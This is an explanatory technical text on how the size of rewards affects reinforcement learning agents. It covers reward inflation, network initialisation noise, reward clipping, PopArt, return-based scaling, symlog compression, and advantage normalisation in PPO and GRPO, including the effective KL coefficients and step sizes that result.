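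Reward inflation can change which action looks best. Suppose action 1 earned 1.0 a million steps ago and action 2 earned 0.9 recently. In the buffer, the second reward is 1.10 times as large as the first, so the worse action appears better. When rewards are positive, inflation favours recent actions, which are often the ones the agent's improved policy takes. When rewards are negative, inflation makes recent actions look worse. Inflation helped slightly on Pusher and made no difference on Reacher, the two tasks with negative returns.

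To test this explanation, Lee, Kim and colleagues left the rewards unchanged and trained SAC more often on recent experience, with weights that fell at the same 2% rate. SAC then scored 76.8, achieving about two thirds of the gain from inflation. They regard this gain as marginal, and scores varied widely between runs, but the result suggests that emphasis on recent data accounts for part of the effect.

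A second check used TD3, which is much like SAC but has no entropy bonus and explores by adding random noise of a fixed size to its actions. With eight runs per task, inflation raised the return averaged over training on seven of the eight tasks, though usually by less than the spread between runs. Final scores rose on six tasks and fell on Swimmer and Ant. Inflation can therefore help without a temperature, but the gains were smaller than with SAC. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in SAC may come from how rewards interact with its entropy bonus.

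The cleanest test used Q-learning with a table that started at zero, where a constant reward scale has no effect. The agent had to cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. Over 32 runs, the success rate was 48% with constant rewards, 52% when rewards grew 5% every 100,000 steps, and 58% when they grew 50%. It stayed near 59% even when they grew elevenfold over the same interval. Neither Adam nor neural network errors can explain this gain, because tabular Q-learning uses neither Adam nor a network.

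Inflation also makes old table entries shrink relative to new rewards. If the scale doubles every 100,000 steps, an estimate of 1 that the agent hasn't updated for 200,000 steps is worth only 0.25 in current rewards. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested the effect with an easy goal worth 0.25 and a harder one worth 1. Without inflation, 19% of runs ended up preferring the small reward. This rose to 28% at 10% inflation and to 100% when the scale doubled every 100,000 steps. Exploring for longer removed the problem at rates up to 10%, but 97% of runs still chose the small reward when the scale doubled.

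#### How fast the critic's gradients grow

Lee, Kim and colleagues offer another explanation for the gains with neural networks, which is that larger rewards keep the gradients from fading late in training. They argue that the policy's gradient grows in proportion to the reward scale I and the critic's in proportion to I². The critic's gradient is the error multiplied by the slope of its output with respect to its parameters:

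(target − Q) · ∇Q

The error grows with I once the critic has learned the larger values. The gradient grows with I² only if the slope ∇Q also grows with I, which doesn't follow from Q being I times as large. If Q is a weighted sum of fixed features, ∇Q is the vector of those features and doesn't change, so the gradient grows only with I.

With more layers, the gradient's growth depends on which weights have grown. Suppose Q = u · v, where u and v are weights in two layers, and Q grows from 2 to 8. If v grows from 2 to 8 and u stays at 1, the slope for u grows fourfold and the slope for v stays the same. If both weights double, both slopes double. In both cases, at least part of the gradient grows by less than the square of the scale. The gradients that Lee, Kim and colleagues measured on HalfCheetah grew under inflation and shrank without it, but this shows only the direction of the effect.

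With Adam, larger gradients don't produce larger steps, whatever power of the reward size they scale with, so they can't directly explain faster learning. Lee, Kim and colleagues also found fewer neurons with permanently zero output when rewards grew. On HalfCheetah, the share of these neurons fell from 40% without reward inflation to 38% at 2% inflation and 33% at 10% inflation. But 10% inflation performed worse than none, and a method that restarts inactive neurons cut the share to 12% without consistently improving returns.

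They also tried adjusting the inflation rate during training. The program lowered the rate when the gradients were growing faster than their long-term average and raised it when the gradients were shrinking. This scored 92.8 on the robot tasks and 247.2 on the Atari games, where it did slightly better than fixed inflation.

Rewards can't be inflated forever, because the values the critic has to learn would grow without limit. If the inflation stops, the older rewards eventually leave the buffer, and the agent returns to ordinary learning with rewards multiplied by a constant.

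## Reward size against the errors of neural networks

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant c doesn't change what Q-learning does when its table starts at zero, because every entry is always c times as large as it would otherwise be. Most modern agents replace the table with a neural network, which computes Q-values from a description of the state. Such an agent can behave differently when the rewards are rescaled, even if it has no entropy bonus or KL penalty.

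In a neural network, multiplying the rewards by c doesn't simply multiply the estimates and errors by c throughout training, because the weights start at random values and the layers multiply one another. Sharing weights between states isn't the cause, since a weighted sum of fixed features, Q = w · x, also shares them. If its weights start at zero and plain gradient descent on the squared error adds η × error × x to them at each step, then rewards c times as large make the weights, estimates and errors c times as large throughout training, just as in the table.

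### Starting outputs and targets

An untrained network produces small random outputs. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, put the typical size of this noise at about 0.01. The noise depends on the initial weights and not on the rewards, so it is 1% of a reward of 1 but ten times a reward of 0.001.

The noise also enters the targets, because Q-learning adds the largest estimate in the next state to the reward. If two actions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the larger error averages 0.0056. A reward of 0.001 is then only a small part of the target.

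Training removes the noise slowly. Suppose all estimates start 0.01 too high, and each round of updates replaces every estimate with its target. The error is then multiplied by γ each round. At γ = 0.99, it takes about 687 rounds to fall to 1% of a reward of 0.001, but it is already 1% of a reward of 1 at the start.

Large rewards cause a different problem, which a network with only two weights can show. Its output is u · v, and both weights start at 0.1, so the output starts at 0.01. Gradient descent on half the squared error, with a target of y, gives

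u ← u + η (y − uv) v

v ← v + η (y − uv) u

The table shows how training goes with η = 0.1, and with η = 0.1 divided by the target.

| Target | η = 0.1 | η = 0.1 / target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% of the target after about 220 steps | about 22 steps |
| 1 | 90% of the target after 34 steps | 34 steps |
| 100 | output goes to 1.2, 143, 1,576 and then 34 million | about 58 steps |

Once the output is close to the target, u² + v² is about 2y, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2ηy. The error shrinks by only 2% per step with a target of 0.1, but grows 19-fold and changes sign at each step with a target of 100. Training is stable only if ηy is less than 1.

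Dividing η by the target fixes the instability, but the runs still take different numbers of steps because the network starts at 0.01 in every case. The runs would match exactly only if the starting weights also grew with the square root of c.

Adam prevents this explosion because its steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, but larger outputs still need larger weights, which take more updates to reach. At a learning rate of 0.0003, both weights take about 33,000 updates to grow from 0.1 to 10 and output 100, compared with about 3,000 to grow from 0.1 to 1 and output 1.

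### When an error changes the action

An agent compares Q-values, so what matters is the error in the difference between them. If action 1 is better than action 2 by a gap g, and the network's estimate of that gap is off by e, a greedy agent chooses wrongly when e is negative and larger than g in size. A softmax policy chooses with log-odds

ln(π(a₁)/π(a₂)) = (g + e)/α

so the error shifts the log-odds by e/α. The table uses the task with rewards of 1 and 0 and an error of −0.5 that doesn't change with the reward scale. Each of the last two columns gives the probability of the better action without the error and then with it.

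| Reward scale | True gap | Estimated gap | Greedy choice | α = 1 | α multiplied by the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | wrong | 0.525, 0.401 | 0.731, 0.018 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | right | 0.731, 0.622 | 0.731, 0.622 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5 | right | 0.99995, 0.99993 | 0.731, 0.721 |

Converting the temperature keeps the exact soft-optimal policy the same, but it doesn't protect the policy from a fixed error. At a scale of 0.1, the conversion makes the damage worse because the smaller temperature magnifies the error. If the error were always half the true gap, the last column would show 0.731 and 0.622 at every scale. Rescaling doesn't change the effect of such relative errors, though they can still harm the policy.

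Some of a neural network's errors grow with the rewards, and others don't. Averaging 100 noisy returns leaves an error of a tenth of their standard deviation, which grows with the rewards. The noise from the network's random initial weights doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. Neither do the errors caused by Adam, which changes every weight by a similar amount whatever the reward scale. For example, suppose 256 features of size 1 feed the output and one update changes each weight by 0.0002, the layer width and learning rate that Schaul and colleagues used. That update can move the output by up to about 0.05, whether the rewards are 0.01 or 100.

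The gaps between action values are often small even when rewards are not. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now and 0.99 if it comes one step later. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the agent ranks the two wrongly 24% of the time. With the same errors, it ranks them wrongly 47% of the time if rewards are a tenth as large, and practically never if they are 100 times as large.

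### Experiments with rescaled rewards

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested reward scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, a study of why reinforcement learning results are hard to reproduce. They used DDPG, in which one network outputs a single action for each state and another estimates that action's Q-value. DDPG has no entropy bonus, so reward scale cannot affect it through the ratio of reward to temperature.

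"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" tested DDPG with rewards multiplied by different constants on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with five runs per setting. It repeated the tests with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread. In one set of HalfCheetah runs, DDPG failed to learn at scales below 0.01. Very small scales hurt it on both robots, while scales of 1 and 10 often worked well. Earlier papers had often used 0.1.

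Layer normalisation changed how the reward scale affected the results, which Henderson and colleagues took as a sign that the effect came from deep networks and gradient-based training. The results were otherwise inconsistent between robots and scales. Five runs are also few. When Henderson and colleagues split ten runs of another algorithm, differing only in random seed, into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. The complete failures at tiny scales are therefore better evidence than the differences between neighbouring scales.

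DDPG's default settings included a penalty on the size of the critic's weights, with a coefficient of 0.01, which may have caused part of the failure. In the two-weight network, adding a penalty of λ(u² + v²)/2 to the loss changes the best output from y to y − λ, or to 0 if the target y is below λ. With λ = 0.01, a target of 1 becomes 0.99, a target of 0.1 becomes 0.09, and a target of 0.01 becomes 0. The reduction doesn't shrink with the target, so it can erase small rewards altogether. Henderson and colleagues didn't vary the penalty together with the reward scale.

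Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, looked for the cause in ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A unit whose input is negative for all the data outputs zero and its own weights receive no gradient, so it may stop learning for a long time. Wu and colleagues counted the units that were inactive for an entire batch of data.

The experiments tested DDPG and A2C, which trains an actor and a critic on fresh experience from several copies of the environment. The critic trained on rewards multiplied by c, and its estimates were divided by c before being passed to the actor. The actor therefore received advantages of the usual size, so any effect of c had to come from the critic.

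With A2C on the Walker2d robot, a reward scale of 0.5 led to more inactive units and kept the agent from finding a satisfactory solution. DDPG was less sensitive. Initial noise can't easily explain such a large effect on A2C, since halving the rewards only doubles the relative size of the noise.

Wu and colleagues argue that small targets push the units' outputs down, and that a unit can then fall below zero and stay there. Suppose a unit has an input of 1, a weight of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1, so it outputs 0.3. With an exaggerated learning rate of 0.6, one step towards a target of 1 raises the output to 1.14. One step towards a target of 0.03 lowers the sum of weight and bias to −0.024, so the unit outputs zero and gets no further gradient from that input.

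This is also why rescaling rewards differs from changing the learning rate. A smaller learning rate shortens both steps without changing their directions, but a smaller target can reverse a step's direction. In the experiments, higher learning rates produced more inactive units, while larger rewards produced fewer.

Inactive units can't be the whole explanation. Leaky ReLU is a variant that lets through a small fraction of a negative input, so its units can't become inactive in this way, but it generally performed worse than ordinary ReLU and still depended on reward scale. Two of the higher learning rates also produced better returns than lower ones despite causing more inactive units. Wu and colleagues found that a scale of 5 or 10 usually did no harm, but very large rewards could make training unstable.

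*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes a case where rewards were too large. An agent chose a setting of an evolutionary algorithm at each step, and its reward was the improvement in the solution minus the number of evaluations the step used. The range of rewards grew with the problem size, and DDQN, a variant of DQN, became ineffective on larger problems. Dividing the rewards by the problem size helped DDQN far more than it helped PPO. Even with scaled rewards, DDQN performed best early in training and later diverged.

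### Clipping rewards

The original DQN handled differences in reward size between Atari games by clipping each reward:

r ← max(−1, min(1, r))

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 means that no return can be larger than 100 at γ = 0.99. It preserves the sign of every reward and leaves rewards already in that range unchanged, but it removes differences in size between larger ones. If one path earns a single reward of 10 and another earns two rewards of 1, the first is better, but clipping makes the second look better.

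Clipping also depends on the reward scale. Rewards of 0.2 and 0.5 pass through unchanged, but if they are first multiplied by 10, both are clipped to 1. Replacing each reward with its sign would give the same result at any positive scale, but it would discard even more information.

Schaul and colleagues note that clipping makes some Atari games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve and limits performance in others. But clipping produced the highest mean score of the scaling methods they compared on a standard agent. They explain that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to be a good strategy in many Atari games, so clipping helps there by replacing the task with an easier one that has similar solutions.

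### Normalising the targets with PopArt

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced PopArt, which keeps the task and changes the numbers the network has to fit. The algorithm tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and trains a network g on

(y − μ)/σ

The value estimate in the original units is

f = σ g + μ

The network's targets therefore have a typical size of about 1, and a large estimate no longer requires large weights. In the two-weight example, every target would be similar to y = 1.

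The difficulty is that μ and σ change during training, and each change would also alter estimates that were already correct. Suppose g outputs 2 with σ = 1 and μ = 0, so f = 2. If new data change σ to 10 and μ to 5, the same g would give f = 25. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights w and bias b of the network's last layer:

w′ = w σ/σ′

b′ = (σ b + μ − μ′)/σ′

The primes mark the new values. The output g becomes −0.3, and f is again 10 × (−0.3) + 5 = 2. Pop-Art stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

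Preserving outputs also preserves the network's initial noise, which is a drawback when rewards are tiny. If the scale σ starts at 1 and falls to 0.001, an initial output of 0.01 becomes 10 in normalised units. The network then has to unlearn an error ten times the typical size of its targets.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applied the method to an agent that learns many tasks. At each step, the program trains the network, updates the statistics, and then adjusts the last layer. New data get a weight of 0.0003, so the statistics mostly reflect the last few thousand updates. The program keeps σ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000, so the method depends on reward size when σ would otherwise fall outside that range.

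With this order, the first training step on an unusually large reward still uses the old σ. If σ is 0.01 and the target is 100, the network trains on a normalised target of about 10,000. The paper notes that the statistics could be updated first, but reports that this was unnecessary.

PopArt's speed of adaptation caused trouble when Schaul and colleagues tested it on the Atari game Asterix. The game's score counter resets after reaching one million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's loss then jumped, and its performance collapsed repeatedly. They hadn't tuned PopArt's settings, and such a reset can disrupt any agent, but their own method remained stable in the same game.

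### Dividing errors by the size of returns

Return-based scaling, the method of Schaul and colleagues, leaves the value estimates in their original units and divides each error δ by a number σ. To find a suitable σ, they estimate how large errors are early in training, before the network has learned much. The error is

δ = R + γV′ − V = R + γ(V′ − V) − (1 − γ)V

where V and V′ are the estimated values of the current and next states. They treat the three parts as independent, so their variances add up. They then replace the unknown values with observed returns G and drop the smaller terms, which leaves

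σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) · E[G²]

The discount factor has a variance because the algorithm sets it to zero at the end of an episode. For an episode of T steps, Var(γ) is roughly 1/T. The second term therefore accounts for the large error that can occur when an episode ends and the expected future reward drops to zero.

Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step of a 100-step episode, with γ = 0.99. The rewards have a standard deviation of zero, so it can't be used as a divisor. The average squared return is about 1,713 and Var(γ) is 0.0097, which gives σ = 4.1. Multiplying the rewards by c also multiplies σ by c, so the scaled error stays the same if the estimates are multiplied by c too.

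The program calculates these statistics from all the data the agent has seen. It includes each new batch before training on it, so a first large reward can't cause an enormous update. It also keeps σ from falling below the initial noise of about 0.01, which avoids dividing by zero before the first reward arrives. The method therefore stops compensating when σ would otherwise be below that limit.

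Dividing by the size of the agent's current errors can destabilize learning, as Schaul and colleagues show in a small regression problem where every target is zero. As the error shrinks, the division magnifies what remains, until the updates become unstable and the error jumps by a factor of 1,000. The cycle then repeats. Return-based scaling avoids this because returns don't shrink when the network becomes more accurate.

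They tested the method on 57 Atari games with one run per game, using R2D2, a DQN-like agent with memory. With one value output, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference. They attribute this mainly to Adam, which already compensated for most differences in gradient size. When they replaced Adam with a plain optimizer, the agent played about as well as one taking random actions, whatever the learning rate.

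In one experiment, the network had ten value outputs, for five discount factors, each with and without reward clipping. Typical losses differed by about a factor of 100 between discount factors, and by even more between clipped and unclipped rewards. Applying return-based scaling to each output separately greatly increased the score. PopArt did almost as well, but its median score was much lower. Adam couldn't scale the outputs separately, because it receives only their combined gradient, which the largest losses dominate.

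The benefit of scaling here came from balancing several objectives. With only one run per game, smaller differences are uncertain. The method also doesn't set the ratio of reward to temperature. The values remain in their original units, so a softmax policy still needs a temperature matched to their scale.

Rescaling rewards also doesn't remove an offset. In Skiing, every step has a large negative reward, and a network whose output started near zero needed up to 500 million frames to get its average value right. Starting the output at the average return sped up learning in three runs.

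### Compressing large values

DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,000 into 6.9, so one network can fit returns of very different sizes. It barely changes values near zero, so 0.01 becomes 0.00995. Symlog therefore prevents huge targets but doesn't keep tiny rewards from being lost in the network's initial noise.

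Symlog preserves signs and order, but not averages. Suppose an action returns 0 or 1,000 with equal probability. A network trained with squared error on the compressed returns learns their average, 3.45. Undoing the compression gives 30.6, although the average return is 500. An agent that compared these estimates would choose an action that always returns 100, because the network estimates that return correctly. This distortion grows with reward size, because symlog is nearly linear only for small numbers.

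Some agents go further and turn value prediction into classification. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, describes an example in detail. The network assigns probabilities to 601 fixed points from −300 to 300, and the average of the points is its prediction. The program first compresses each target with

h(x) = sign(x) · (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

and then splits it between the two nearest points so that their average is exact. A target of 1,000 becomes 31.64, so the point at 31 gets a weight of 0.36 and the point at 32 gets 0.64. To read off a value, the program averages the points and undoes the compression.

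The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from the target weights. Its gradient for each of the network's outputs is proportional to

p − w

where w is now the target weight of that point. The difference always lies between −1 and 1, whatever the size of the reward, so a huge target can't cause a huge gradient. With squared error, the gradient grows with the error.

Small rewards again produce targets that barely differ from the target for no reward. A target of 0.001 compresses to 0.0005, so the network has to put a probability of 0.0005 on the point at 1 and the rest on the point at 0. Averaging before undoing the compression also distorts the estimates of random returns, though less than symlog does. For a return of 0 or 1,000 with equal probability, the estimate is 273 instead of 500.

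When it trains its policy, DreamerV3 applies a separate correction called percentile scaling. It divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that gap is larger than 1. This keeps large returns in proportion to a fixed entropy coefficient and avoids magnifying the noise in small returns. While the gap stays below 1, multiplying the rewards still changes their weight relative to entropy.

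*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) added DreamerV3's techniques to PPO. The modified PPO did well with the same settings in environments with very different reward scales, which the original PPO could not do. But the techniques didn't improve performance in general. Percentile scaling and two smaller changes helped slightly when rewards weren't clipped and hurt slightly when they were. The techniques are therefore mostly useful when nothing else controls reward size.

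### Rescaled rewards and discovered learning rules

Researchers have recently used computers to search for learning rules instead of designing them by hand. One such rule is Disco103, a neural network that determines how an agent is updated. It has a memory that persists between updates and keeps running averages of the size of advantages and errors. Its values use the classification method just described.

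Luo tested Disco103 on Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. He multiplied the rewards by seven constants from 0.001 to 1,000 and trained 12 agents with each. He then repeated the tests while erasing the rule's memory after every update, and while freezing its running averages. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the best possible score.

| Reward scale | Disco103 | Memory erased | Running averages frozen |
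|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.176 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

Large rewards caused no trouble even without the memory, as expected from a loss with bounded gradients. Small rewards required both the memory and the running averages. Changing the compression function or the range of the fixed points didn't remove the need for the memory at a scale of 0.001.

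The memory seems to hold information about reward size. Luo copied the memory of agents trained at one scale into new agents learning at a scale of 0.001. When the copied memory was kept fixed, the new agents scored 0.93 with memory from a scale of 0.001 and 0.02 with memory from a scale of 1,000. The latter score was 0.53 if the memory could change during training.

The robustness has limits. In a second set of runs at a scale of 0.001, the unmodified rule scored 0.68, compared with 0.83 in the first set, and scores varied widely within both sets. On a longer version of Catch, it scored only 0.14 at that scale.

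Luo also tested A2C on Catch with and without PopArt, again with 12 runs per setting:

| Reward scale | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt solved the problem of large rewards but did not help with small ones. Without it, multiplying rewards by 1,000 makes the value loss a million times as large, and the policy's gradient then makes up only a small part of A2C's clipped gradient.

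The entropy bonus probably explains the failure when rewards are scaled by 0.001. Catching the ball gives a reward of 1 and missing it gives −1, so the scaled difference is 0.002. A2C used an entropy coefficient of 0.01, so a policy that balances reward against entropy would make a winning move only e^(0.002/0.01) ≈ 1.22 times as likely as a losing one. PopArt normalises the critic's targets, but it doesn't change this ratio if the advantages reach the actor in their original units.

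Luo's other test used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and did not include PopArt. He trained A2C and Disco103 on Breakout and Freeway at five reward scales, with eight runs per setting. The table gives the reward rate, divided by the reward scale, as a fraction of the rate at a scale of 1.

| Reward scale | Breakout, A2C | Breakout, Disco103 | Freeway, A2C | Freeway, Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
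| 0.01 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 0.003 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 1.05 | at least 0.8 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 1.46 |

On Breakout, reward scale hardly mattered, and Disco103 stayed above 0.8 at every scale even with its memory erased. On Freeway, small rewards nearly stopped A2C from learning and badly hurt Disco103. One likely reason is that rewards are rarer in Freeway. At a scale of 1, A2C earned about 0.084 reward per step in Breakout and 0.009 in Freeway, so a Freeway agent's reward is much smaller relative to the noise and the entropy bonus.

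The Freeway results for Disco103 are also very uncertain, because some runs learned little even at a scale of 1. At a scale of 100, the 95% interval for its ratio is 1.1 to 39. In a separate comparison at a scale of 0.01, PPO with Adam earned more than Disco103 on Freeway. At that scale, OPEN, an optimizer that is itself a trained network, also earned more than Disco103 on Freeway but less on Breakout.

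## Dividing advantages by their own spread

Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in every batch of experience before they use them to train the policy. They subtract the mean μ of the batch and divide by its standard deviation σ:

Â = (A − μ) / (σ + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The batch usually covers many states, and one σ serves for all of them.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does the same separately for each prompt. Developers use it widely to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. In the standard version, as given in *EXPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the model answers one prompt several times, the reward of each answer replaces A, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that group of rewards. The group's mean serves as the estimate of the prompt's value, so GRPO needs no critic.

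Suppose the model answers a prompt eight times, two answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If a correct answer earns 100, the mean is 25 and the standard deviation is 43.3, and the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58.

### Why the scale cancels

Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, prove the general case for returns. If every reward is multiplied by c and then raised by b, each return G becomes cG + B, where B is the total effect of the offset. The mean becomes cμ + B and the standard deviation becomes cσ, so the normalised return is

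(cG + B − cμ − B) / (cσ) = (G − μ) / σ

which is what it was before. The policy gradient uses only this number, so it doesn't change either. The constant c can even differ from one batch to the next, because each batch supplies its own σ. PopArt and Adam rely on running averages, so they take time to adjust to a new scale.

The scale cancels except for the effect of ε. The offset cancels only if B is the same for every return in the batch, as the proof assumes. In an episode of 150 steps with γ = 0.95, an offset of 1 raises the return from the first step by almost 20 and the return from the last step by 1. This problem doesn't arise in GRPO when each answer earns a single reward at the end.

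PPO computes its advantages from a critic's estimates, so multiplying the rewards by c multiplies the advantages by exactly c only if the estimates also grow by a factor of c. Dividing the advantages by their spread can't correct the errors of a critic that hasn't yet learned the larger values.

### Before or after the division

What happens to a KL penalty or an entropy bonus depends on when the program adds it. One option is to subtract the penalty from each answer's reward first:

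r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The program then divides the whole expression by its standard deviation. This scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so β is still in reward units per nat, and multiplying the rewards by 10 still weakens the penalty tenfold relative to the reward.

The standard GRPO loss, as Lin and colleagues give it, instead normalises the rewards alone and subtracts β times the KL divergence afterwards. Leaving out the clipping that limits each update, the gradient for one prompt is

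(1/σ) ∇E[r] − β ∇KL = (1/σ) ( ∇E[r] − βσ ∇KL )

The bracket on the right is the gradient for raw rewards with a coefficient of βσ. The factor σ has the units of reward, and β no longer has them. If the rewards become ten times as large, σ and βσ do too, so nobody has to rescale the coefficient by hand.

The same applies to PPO when the entropy bonus enters the loss after the division. An entropy coefficient of 0.01 then acts as a temperature of 0.5 when the advantages have a standard deviation of 50, and as a temperature of 0.0002 when the standard deviation is 0.02. Zheng and colleagues divided the reward model's scores before subtracting the KL penalty, which set the ratio of scores to penalty. Normalising the resulting advantages as well would change the size of the update but not that ratio.

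Altmann and colleagues' experiments show what happens to a fixed-size term added before the division. Several agents learn together in games where each gains by exploiting the others but all do better by cooperating. In the simplest game, the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. In one existing method, MATE, agents encourage cooperation by giving each other tokens, which count as reward. With these payoffs, a token has to be worth at least 1 to make cooperation worthwhile. With payoffs five times as large, it has to be worth at least 5.

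All the agents trained on normalised returns, with 20 runs per setting. Altmann and colleagues changed the size of the payoffs during training in four ways, one of which raised them steadily to five times their original size. MATE's tokens stayed at 1, and its cooperation deteriorated in all but one combination of game and schedule. Their alternative, DRIVE, computes the incentives from differences between the agents' rewards, so the incentives grow with the payoffs. It maintained cooperation, apart from brief dips when the schedule took the payoffs close to zero. Normalisation made the size of the total reward irrelevant in both methods, but it couldn't restore the balance between the payoffs and MATE's tokens within that total.

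### A separate coefficient for each prompt

Because GRPO calculates σ for each prompt, each prompt gets its own effective KL coefficient. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a success rate of p,

σ = √(p(1 − p))

The standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is at most 0.5, so dividing advantages by it at least halves the effective coefficient. The coefficient becomes 0.5β for a prompt the model solves half the time and 0.22β for one it solves 5% of the time.

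Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, work out how far the best policy then moves. By the variance rule for small rewards, its divergence from the reference is about Var(r)/(2β²). The variance of right-or-wrong rewards is p(1 − p), and the variance of rewards divided by their own standard deviation is always 1. The two cases are therefore

raw rewards: KL ≈ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

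after division: KL ≈ 1 / (2β²)

The first formula gives 0.125/β² at p = 0.5 and 0.024/β² at p = 0.05. The second gives 0.5/β² for both prompts. Division therefore raises the divergence fourfold at p = 0.5 and 21-fold at p = 0.05, as long as the approximation is accurate. The table compares the approximation with exact values, in nats, with σ fixed at its starting value.

| β | Success rate before training | Raw, formula | Raw, exact | Divided, formula | Divided, exact |
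|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.00024 | 0.00025 | 0.0050 | 0.0066 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.043 | 0.5 | 2.08 |

The formula works well at β = 10. At β = 1, it underestimates the result after division for the hard prompt by a factor of four, so the policy no longer moves equally far on the two prompts. The best policy for raw rewards at β = 1 solves the first prompt 73% of the time and the hard one 13% of the time. After division, the rates are 88% and 84%. The penalty that keeps the model close to its reference on the hard prompt with raw rewards barely restrains it after division.

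With only eight answers per prompt, the effective KL coefficient differs between prompts by much less than σ suggests. When the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Every reward in such a group equals the mean, so the rewards produce no gradient, but the KL penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference. Averaged over all groups, the penalty acts like a coefficient of about 0.40β, compared with 0.22β in the formula for very large groups. For a prompt with a success rate of one half, it acts like 0.54β.

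The effective coefficient also changes as the model improves. In very large groups, as a prompt's success rate goes from 0.05 to 0.5 and then 0.95, its coefficient rises from 0.22β to 0.5β and falls back to 0.22β. Lin and colleagues argue that the penalty should instead be loose while the model fails and tight once it succeeds. Their method, EXPO, multiplies β by a factor that grows with the batch's average accuracy. Dividing by σ partly undoes this on easy prompts, because σ shrinks there while the factor grows.

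EXPO also chooses training questions differently, favouring those with a success rate near one half. A model with 8 billion parameters trained with EXPO solved 76.7% of the problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 63.3% with GRPO. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of four. The average gain over six benchmarks was 2.7 percentage points. These gains come from both changes together.

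Some recent training runs on problems with checkable answers have no KL penalty. In these runs, dividing advantages by their spread affects training by changing the size of each prompt's update, since there is no regulariser to balance against the reward.

### A different step size for each prompt

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat the division as an adaptive step size in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. Without a KL penalty, the GRPO gradient for a prompt is the ordinary gradient divided by σ, so GRPO uses a larger step size on prompts whose answers get similar rewards.

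Their argument for dividing by σ is based on curvature, which measures how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move. As in the theorems by Mei and colleagues, a safe step is the inverse of the curvature. Ge and colleagues prove that a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times p(1 − p) at the current policy, and at most a constant times σ in a neighbourhood of that policy. Dividing by σ therefore gives each prompt a step of roughly the safe length.

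They then bound how quickly the gradient shrinks to zero during training. The bound for GRPO equals the bound for the undivided method multiplied by

2.5 × (average σ over prompts and training steps)

This factor is below 1 if the average σ is below 0.4, the value of σ at a success rate of 0.2 or 0.8. If the model solved every prompt half the time, the factor would be 1.25 and the guarantee for GRPO would be worse. At a success rate of 0.05, the factor would be 0.54. The theorem assumes that each question has a single correct answer, that training uses the exact gradient, and that the gradients of different prompts don't interfere with each other.

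On the mathematics problems of GSM8K and MATH, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned better when advantages were divided by each prompt's σ than when they were divided by one σ for the whole batch or not divided at all. The improvement appeared in the middle of training, when the spread varied most between prompts. With 7 billion parameters, the three versions were statistically indistinguishable. Ge and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, which predicts a gain only when prompts have different spreads.

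A fourth version, IS-GRPO, samples questions in proportion to their σ and kept a small lead on the larger model. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from choosing which questions to emphasize, which a program can also do without dividing any reward.

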